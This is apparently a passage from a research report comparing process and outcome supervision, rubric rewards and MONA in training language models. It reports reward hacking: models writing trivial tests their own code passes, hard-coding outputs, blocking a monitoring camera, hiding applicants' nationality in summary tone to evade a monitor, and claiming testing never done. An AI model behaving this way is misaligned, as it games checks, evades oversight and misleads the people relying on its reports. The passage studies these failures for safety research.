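Training a model to imitate written solutions affected its reasoning error much more than the choice of reward model did. For the model trained this way, replacing the outcome-trained reward model with a process reward model reduced reasoning error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the noise. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome-trained one, so the comparison shows what a small number of step labels adds to outcome labels.

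The outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. This would explain why training against its scores led to a reasoning error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on right answers. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. If flattery raises users' ratings, for example, training a model to predict those ratings would not teach it to mark flattery as a mistake.

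Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems from the MATH dataset, models based on GPT-4, and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The team used the reward models only to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem, not to train the model that wrote them.

With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a wrong final answer for 21.8% of the 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-trained reward model, and the margin widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions in mathematics and science, the process reward model picked a wrong final answer 27.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the outcome-trained model and 38.7% for majority voting.

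These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. To get the most from the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The outcome-trained model learned from an unselected set about ten times larger.

For a fairer test, the team trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Some of the small models learned from a label for each step up to the first mistake. Others learned from one label for the whole solution, which was marked correct only if the large model accepted every step. The rest learned only whether the final answer was right. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and whole-solution labels worked better than checking only the final answer.

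This comparison separates the effect of more detailed labels from the effect of a stricter standard. The same judge produced the step labels and the whole-solution verdicts using the same standard, so the difference between them must come from the extra detail in the step labels. Whole-solution verdicts and answer checks both provide one label per solution, so the difference between those two comes from the standard. A stricter judge can therefore improve a reward model even without labelling the steps.

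Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit of detailed feedback to the difficulty of finding where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking the first error gives the reward model much more information than marking the whole attempt as wrong. They think their results differ from DeepMind's because they had far more step labels. In their own data, process and outcome supervision also perform about equally when there are few step labels and many outcome labels.

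They graded every chosen solution by its final answer, so they didn't measure reasoning error. Their case for process supervision is that it gets better results, which should appeal even to a user who never reads the steps. ToolComp makes a similar case for tool use, where process reward models beat outcome-trained ones by 11% to 19% at picking a successful attempt. However, a language model produced the labels for training those models, while the human annotators' labels were used to evaluate models.

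### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without being useful. "An hour has sixty minutes" is true but doesn't help calculate the electrician's bill. Early in Lightman and colleagues' project, when a solution could continue from any acceptable step, some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks without ever reaching an answer.

A wrong step can also help a model reach the right answer. Suppose we cut the solution off after a given step, have the model finish it eight times and count how often it reaches $225. After step 2, most attempts would take a fifth of $90, get $18 and end at $213, so perhaps two of the eight would succeed. After step 3, which gives the right $30 for the wrong reason, all eight might succeed. By this measure, the false step 3 is the most valuable step in the solution because it raises the chance of success from 25% to 100%.

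Developers like this way of labelling steps because it needs no human labellers. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also use it to measure the quality of reasoning. They took problems that two models had both answered correctly and completed each partial solution eight times. Steps from the model trained with their method led to right answers 9% to 37% more often, depending on the benchmark. Its partial solutions were therefore easier to complete correctly, but a false step like the electrician's $30 would also have improved its score.

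*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how to turn estimates of a model's chance of success into rewards. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a solution with approach A or approach B. After A, it succeeds 50% of the time, although one continuation always works. After B, it succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next. Its chance of success at the start is therefore 70%.

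If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, approach A with its best continuation earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and approach B earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Training would favour B, although A can succeed every time. If the reward is the change in the chance of success, known as the advantage, then from a starting chance of 0.7, A earns -0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and B earns 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so training would favour A. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantage always leads to the same best policy as the original reward, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one.

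Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success works because the changes always add up to the final chance minus the chance at the start. For the same reason, these rewards cannot reflect an expert's view of the method. They only spread the outcome reward over the steps, so a developer who trains on them is still rewarding results.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

Developers have paid for step labels partly because they expected learning from outcomes alone to need far more data. The main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

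Take solutions of H steps. In situation s the model takes step a and earns a true reward r(s, a), but the developer records only the total:

R = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + ... + r(s_H, a_H)

The developer fits a step reward function so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains on the estimated step rewards as if people had supplied them. This can work because different solutions combine different steps. If solutions that begin with step A score 0.2 higher than otherwise identical ones that begin with step B, then A's estimated reward should be 0.2 higher than B's. The totals may not determine how to divide credit between two steps that always occur together, but the division doesn't affect the total when they do.

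The theorem limits the error in estimating how good a new policy is. Leaving out a constant factor, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded solutions, K is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded data contain that step.

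Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices do not affect later situations. The recorded solutions choose evenly between the options, while the new policy always takes the first. Each of its steps is then twice as common as in the data, so C is 2, but its complete path is 1,024 times as common. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals depends on the ratio for single steps, not, as researchers had feared, on the ratio for complete paths, which doubles with every added step.

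"Up to polynomial factors" means that the data required may still grow with a fixed power of the number of steps. Solving the formula for n gives a factor of H³. For 50 steps, that is 125,000, whereas the path ratio in the example would exceed a quadrillion. So the theorem rules out a disadvantage on the scale of the path ratio, but there could still be one large enough to greatly affect a developer's budget.

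The coverage condition is also hard to meet for language models. A robot can reach the same position by different routes, so data from one route help evaluate another. But a language model's state is normally all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then becomes as demanding as covering complete paths. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded solutions. For models that explore as they learn, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy with feedback on each step but hard with feedback on outcomes alone.

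The most important assumption for the contrast between method and results is that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards. If the true reward deducts a point for each false step, the electrician's bill should score two points below full marks, but an answer check gives it full marks. Step rewards fitted to answer checks estimate which steps lead to right answers, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. The theorem deals with outcome labels that lack detail and doesn't help when the labels measure the wrong thing.

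Lightman and colleagues' whole-solution verdict comes closer to the theorem's assumption because it reflects every step. Step labels still did better, which is compatible with the theorem. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps probably come from the limits of current algorithms. Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

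### Combining step scores with answer checks

In mathematics, checking the final answer is reliable but doesn't show which steps were correct. Several recent methods combine this check with a process reward model, which scores each step but is sometimes wrong. They do this within GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has a model answer each problem several times and rewards each answer based on how far its score is above the group's average.

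When Ye and colleagues tried the obvious approach of adding the average step score to the answer reward, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average, and it became less accurate than a model trained on answer checks alone. Their own method uses step scores only as a filter. It generates more answers than it needs, keeps the right ones with the highest step scores, then trains on the ordinary answer reward. A second version also filters the wrong answers, keeping those with the lowest step scores.

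| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Answer check only | Blended reward | Filter on right answers | Filter on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering still favours solutions that the process reward model scores highly, but among the right answers, every candidate has already passed the check. The gains are modest, and filtering the wrong answers as well made the Llama model worse than using no filter. When Ye and colleagues had Claude look for flawed reasoning in the larger Qwen model's right answers, it found flaws in 8% of them after ordinary training and 6% after training with the filter.

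*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores even more sparingly. It relies on the answer check when at least one answer in a group is right, and uses step scores only when every answer is wrong. GRPO learns nothing from the answer check in that case, because no answer scores above the average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and tries it eight times, every answer will be wrong in 66% of groups. For each step in these groups, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end of the solution, so that the step gets credit for what follows it, and compares the sum with the average for the same problem.

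The researchers also tried VeriGate and a simpler reward, the product of the step scores, each with and without this rule. Averaging their figures for a small Qwen model over six benchmarks gives the following.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards only | 21.7% |
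| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the answer check priority over the step scores, since even the crude method of multiplying the step scores does fairly well under that rule. For a larger model, the paper reports a 12% gain, which is an average of relative gains across benchmarks. Most of it comes from a benchmark of 30 problems on which the model solved three instead of two. Average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

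Agrawal and colleagues prove that the model gains nothing from a habit that raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount. This does not hold for a habit that raises every step score by the same amount. If a process reward model overrates each step of a ten-step solution by 0.1, the sum for the last step rises by 0.1, but the sum for the first step rises by 1.0. Longer solutions could still have an advantage.

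The team also scored the trained models' answers with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.14 and those of the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.03, though both models got less than 2% of these especially hard problems right. This is some evidence of better reasoning, but Math-Shepherd was trained on labels based on whether a step later led to right answers, so its scores don't reflect an expert's opinion of the method either.

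### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one, and developers usually train them only on whether they pick the same answer as a person did. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such models' reasons with those of human judges. They found that the models often make the right choice for the wrong reasons, and that training on the choice alone made their reasons match the judges' less closely.

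Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics but often does in comparisons, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). A maths problem has countless possible answers, whereas a comparison has only two, so a random guess would be right half the time. Research on process supervision in mathematics may therefore understate how much a developer could gain from supervising the reasons behind ordinary preference judgements.

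Supervising the process also led to better outcomes in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on both verdicts and reasons. Agreement with human reasons rose from 25% to 37%, and the model beat versions trained on verdicts alone by an average of 5% on two benchmarks. Using it for RLHF improved results on creative writing tasks by 7%.

This comes closer than the other methods described here to teaching a model why people prefer something. But 37% is still low, though some of the mismatches may be harmless, since a reward model's reason can be good even if the human judge did not mention it. The human reasons may also be incomplete.

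### Why step rewards are not expert preferences

Process supervision determines which parts of the work get their own reward. The developer still has to choose a standard for judging those parts, and can use any standard with either process or outcome supervision.

| Standard | One reward for the whole output | A reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | An answer check or a software test | The change in the chance of success |
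| Is it valid? | A verdict that passes only if every step is correct | Marks for correct and incorrect steps |
| Is it well made? | A maintainer's decision to merge a change | A maintainer's ratings of each part of the change |

The maintainers in METR's study applied an expert standard, but a reward based only on their merge decisions would be outcome supervision. Step labels computed from later success provide process supervision without an expert. End users may also care about the steps, like a pupil who wants to understand a solution and not just copy the answer.

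In the original process supervision experiments, annotators judged whether steps were valid, which is closer to checking facts than to expressing a preference. After Uesato and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators, the rest agreed 92% of the time on where a solution first went wrong. The MultiPref experts, who chose the better of two answers, disagreed about half the time.

Rewarding steps also affects when the judge decides, because a person can rate a step before its consequences are known. Uesato and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a model gains nothing from manipulating a user's later ratings if those ratings don't affect the reward for its earlier actions. But the judge has to understand the step well enough to foresee where it leads, which is difficult in fields such as chip design, where a layout can perform well for reasons its designers don't understand.

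Lightman and colleagues' labellers had one way to record a dislike of the method, which was to give a neutral label to a poor but valid suggestion. The team later chose to count neutral steps as good because the system solved 78.2% of the problems that way, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as bad. That choice makes sense for finding right answers, but it gave a clumsy valid step the same credit as an elegant one.

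## Hidden shortcuts under both kinds of reward

A hidden shortcut is a form of reward hacking in which an output passes its check although the model did not do the required work, and the judge cannot easily see this. Rewards for results can improve a model's reasoning, but they leave many shortcuts in place and create new ones when a shortcut works more reliably than doing the work. Rewards for method remove some shortcuts and create others, because a model can learn to produce the signs of good method. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the common argument that rewards for results create shortcuts and rewards for method remove them.

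### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Mathematics is a good field for counting shortcuts because mathematicians can check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025 whose developers had rewarded them for right answers. The team used 146 competition problems that require an answer rather than a proof. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience compared the models' solutions with official ones, and three different experts reviewed each label in turn.

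| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rounds of the Chinese olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 49.6% of those right answers rested on sound reasoning. A solution failed if even one step did not follow from the earlier ones. It also failed if it guessed a rule from a few examples, though a contest that marks only the final number would accept the result. For OpenMathReasoning, the paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of solutions with flaws, but its table gives the same figure as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, so the text is probably wrong.

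In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Four annotators then helped sort the flawed solutions that still reached the right answer into six types. The electrician's bill, in which two errors cancel, would be a "numerical coincidence". The most common flaw was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

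The team was most interested in the type called the "miracle step", in which a derivation breaks down and the right answer appears anyway. One problem required finding every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and presented it as the only solution.

To find out where such answers come from, the team made the model give 64 candidate answers to each problem without showing any working. The candidates included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. In the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers before this training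 began, but they acknowledge that the link is a correlation and that the model may also have used cues in the problems to narrow the range.

Stronger models of the time also reached right answers through invalid reasoning, though less often. The team picked 32 problems on which every right answer from the small model had this flaw. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 had invalid reasoning. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because of how the team chose the set. All the models are well behind the best of late 2026.

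### Whether outcome rewards breed shortcuts

Finding many flaws after outcome training does not show that the training caused them, since the models may have reasoned even worse beforehand. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding right answers usually improves reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is then pα + (1 - p)β. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average, so before rescaling, the typical advantages are:

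Sound reasoning: (1 - p)(α - β)

Unsound reasoning: -p(α - β)

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

Suppose 30% of solutions are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound solutions do so 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.55. Sound solutions score 0.35 above the average and unsound ones 0.15 below, so training favours sound reasoning. But 51% of the right answers still come from unsound solutions (0.28 out of 0.55). Guo and colleagues' finding could therefore have come from a model that outcome training was steadily improving.

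However, the theorem compares averages, and a particular shortcut can do much better than the average unsound solution. Suppose that in the same example a tenth of all solutions recall a memorised answer and are right 95% of the time. The other unsound solutions must then be right about 31% of the time to keep the average at 40%. Recall scores 0.40 above the average reward, a larger margin than sound reasoning gets. Training would therefore favour sound reasoning over bad guesses, but favour miracle steps even more.

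Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it that was rewarded in training only for right answers. Another language model checked each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained version was more likely than the original to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning, whether given a few attempts or 1,024. It had no such advantage on a benchmark with many physics problems, which were unlike its training problems.

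When the researchers repeated the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. Checking answers can do little to correct these flaws, because GRPO provides little training signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

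The theorem's condition can also fail, and Wen and colleagues accept that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. When honest attempts at a hard problem often fail and a loophole nearly always works, β is greater than α, and the outcome reward reinforces the shortcut. In the coding experiment *Steering RL Training*, a small model that could earn its reward through a loophole used it in about 79% of evaluated answers after training, compared with almost none before.

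### Training on a reasoning rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, which targeted the six types of flaw. A rubric might require a solution to show that a division was allowed, or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. The criteria had to allow any valid method. A second small model learned to score each solution from 0 to 10 using the rubrics, and this score became the training reward.

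On the 2024 AIME problems, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The paper's figures also imply that the chance of at least one right answer, with or without sound reasoning, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Rewarding method therefore also improved results, as it did for Lightman and colleagues with step labels. Some kinds of flaw became much rarer.

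| Flaw in a solution with a right answer | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors probably rose because the solutions got longer, which left more room for mistakes. Mang and colleagues argue that the model was not gaming the rubric by writing more, because longer solutions were less likely to pass the final check of their reasoning (a correlation of -0.24). But they measured this correlation with the final check rather than the training reward, and harder problems usually need longer solutions, so the rubric scores could still have favoured length.

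Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small scoring model, and judged the final solutions. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The scoring model was less reliable. Even among the solutions it gave a perfect 10, 17.6% had a right answer but invalid reasoning. Training lasted only 200 steps, and a longer run would have given the rubric-trained model more opportunity to learn which invalid solutions earn full marks.

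### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

In mathematics, people largely agree on what makes a step valid, but a medical question needs a rubric that describes a good answer. Developers usually have a language model, the grader, decide which of the rubric's criteria an answer meets. The reward is the share of the criteria's total weight that the answer earns. It can be wrong because the grader gives undeserved credit or because the rubric omits something that matters.

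In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the grader's score and the panel's must come from how they applied the rubric.

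Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for and counted how often the whole panel rejected that credit. Judges also compared the trained model with the original on overall quality, without using a rubric.

| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credit rejected by the panel, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
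| New credit rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, medical | -2.26 | -0.95 |
| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, science | -1.65 | -0.31 |

With the weak grader, a growing share of what the model learned was how to earn undeserved credit. The grader often gave credit for answers that met only some parts of a criterion, or inferred claims that the answers never made. The better grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. It reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it.

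The remaining loss came largely from the rubric. In the medical run with the better grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. It rated the trained model's answers more complete (by 1.07 points out of 7) but less accurate (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91).

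About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to avoiding something undesirable or to being correct. A ten-point rubric might give one point for each of nine facts and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts would score 6, while a long answer with eight of them and three false statements would score 8. Even a perfect grader would give these scores, because the fault is in the rubric.

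The trained model followed this incentive. It met 42.5% of the criteria that rewarded content, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers got longer and contained more factual claims and more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. To test the cause directly, they would need to give more weight to avoiding errors and retrain the model.

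A rubric can easily end up lopsided because an expert can list the facts that an answer about chest pain should contain, but not every way the answer could mislead. The training rubrics came from an automated process, so the study does not directly test training on experts' criteria. But HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gives 76.1% of its weight to content, and when the team evaluated the trained model on it, they found the same conflict between judging with and without the rubric.

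No clinician made the rubric-free comparison, and AI judges may dislike long answers more than patients do. The team had checked the AI panel against human experts on individual criteria, and it agreed with them about as often as people usually agree with one another, but that is weaker evidence of how well its overall preferences match theirs. Still, the increase in false claims is a reason to think the answers got worse and not just longer.

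Experts who mark proofs can make up for some of what a marking scheme leaves out. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts give 435 AI-written proofs marks out of 7, with a marking scheme for each problem. The schemes made AI graders more accurate, reducing the average difference between o3's marks and the experts' from 1.68 points to 1.07. The experts themselves treated the scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, and gave credit for valid approaches it did not cover. A reward that only adds up ticked criteria does not allow for that kind of judgment.

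### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same things throughout training, so a model that finds a shortcut to meeting a criterion can keep using it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this as overfitting to a particular rubric. The obvious remedy is to vary the rubric during training.

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. If a model opens every answer with a list because the rubric rewards being "well-organized", the list adds nothing to the score whenever that criterion is removed. An answer that is good in many ways loses little when any one criterion is removed.

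The team trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score their answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for this model, and the late average covers steps 400 to 600.

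| | Best score | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout had little effect on the best score but slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked best. At 60%, the late medical average was slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. However, at least one of the two main settings improved the late average for every model size in both fields.

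Many rubrics repeat a requirement, which weakens the method. If three criteria all cover clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

The stronger judge also worked from rubrics, so these gains mainly show that dropout makes a weak grader harder to exploit. Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards the presence of content, a random half of the rubric will, on average, have about the same balance. Developers who use dropout still need someone to notice that the answers have become long and unreliable, and to change the rubric.

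### Rewarding a step by its expected value

When a model works in several steps, it can use an early step to make a later check easier to pass. Rewarding each step does not prevent this, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s that maximises

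r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve later prospects. Training does not pass reward from later steps back to earlier ones, so the model can learn a long-term plan only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. For the invoice software, Gemini could write ten correct tests that all use an invoice with a total of zero. A program that always prints zero would pass all of them.

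Suppose thorough and trivial tests each earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA both earn 0.9, so the model gets no extra reward for making its own tests easy.

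The experiment went much as this example suggests. Over ten runs with each method, models trained in the ordinary way learned to write simple tests, earned high rewards and did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same step rewards, and the overseer never had to detect the cheating.

MONA does not prevent shortcuts that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that their model could still have hard-coded the expected output for each test, as reply 1 does with the invoice total. MONA also does not stop a model from persuading the overseer that a bad step is good, which the next section covers.

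MONA's main drawback is that the model can only learn plans whose value the overseer recognises. Suppose a thorough repair of the rounding function takes 0.2 in extra effort now and will save 0.5 later. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can discover the net gain of 0.3 by trying the repair. Under MONA, an overseer who expects the repair to save only 0.1 gives it a total of -0.1, and the model learns to skip it. An experienced maintainer who could better estimate the savings would help, but some good moves surprise even experts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. A model trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move.

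The researchers used a simple game to measure the effect of an overseer's poor foresight. The player is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees the box and ends the game. But the player can also block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the player had to plan further ahead to do well, but planning too far ahead led it to block the camera again. Even with quite inaccurate estimates, one could choose a planning length that gave good results without cheating.

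Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a more realistic overseer in the same game, replacing the perfect overseer with a trained predictor. In the original team's published results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best version also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so poor foresight may not be the main cause of the low rate. A player that rarely pushes a box into the hole also has little opportunity to cheat.

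Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people could not evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose shortcuts they thought developers could handle by monitoring.

### Imitating good method

With outcome rewards, no one checks how the model reached its result. With rewards for method, evaluators do check, but they usually see only the method shown in the output, and a model can show a good method without using it to reach the result.

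The MONA researchers created a clear example of this with loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

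MONA prevented hidden signals as long as approval did not depend on results. The signals returned when the team based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model made decisions from each summary. Hindsight feedback may carry the same risk, although it helped in Liang and colleagues' artificial shop because it exposed false claims about products. Farquhar and colleagues argue that rewarding more capable models for later results encourages them to set up shortcuts over several steps.

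Imitation can be much cruder than secret signals. As Yang and colleagues' model trained on the full rubric, it learned what an organised answer looks like. Its answers came to consist largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria for structure but added little content. In science, every answer from late in training ran on until it hit the length limit.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much content a grader needs to see. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it credit for asking.

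To find out how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it but keep the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted the general statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference. If GPT-5.5 sometimes missed part of that content, some of the remaining credit was deserved, but that is unlikely to explain most of it.

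Vague criteria may be as much to blame as careless grading. An answer that mentions regional guidelines meets a criterion such as "considers the patient's location" but would fail "asks where the patient lives". Fan and Yoon revise vague criteria during training and score each answer on whether it meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. They count only the lowest of the three scores, so reassuring phrases cannot make up for missing content. The full method, which also includes a quiz on the facts in each answer, improved accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training.

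The researchers found these faults by changing something and checking the effect. Fan and Yoon deleted the required content, and the credit mostly remained. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality, and the loan decisions got much worse. An expert who only read the summaries would have thought the model was following the rules.

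## Honesty when the reward is a judge's approval

The summaries in the loan experiment misrepresented how the model made its decisions. Models that take shortcuts often write misleading reports, since few judges would approve of an output if the report described the shortcut. Honesty here means that a model accurately reports what it did, what it found and how sure it is.

Honesty is different from being correct and from working carefully. Suppose the model that repaired the rounding function tells the user that it tested the repair on all of last year's invoices, when it tested only one. Its report is false even though the work is good. The model that hard-coded the total did poor work, but it could still honestly report that its change corrects only this invoice and that it has not found the cause. The user would then know to get a proper fix before the next invoice goes out.

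A model can be honest about its confidence and still give wrong answers. If it gives a wrong answer with 70% confidence, it hasn't misreported its confidence as long as about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. A report can also be inaccurate because the model was confused rather than dishonest, and researchers usually have better evidence about whether a report was accurate than about why it was inaccurate.

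A judge who cannot check the two messages about the invoice will probably prefer, and so reward, the one that falsely claims a year's worth of tests.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

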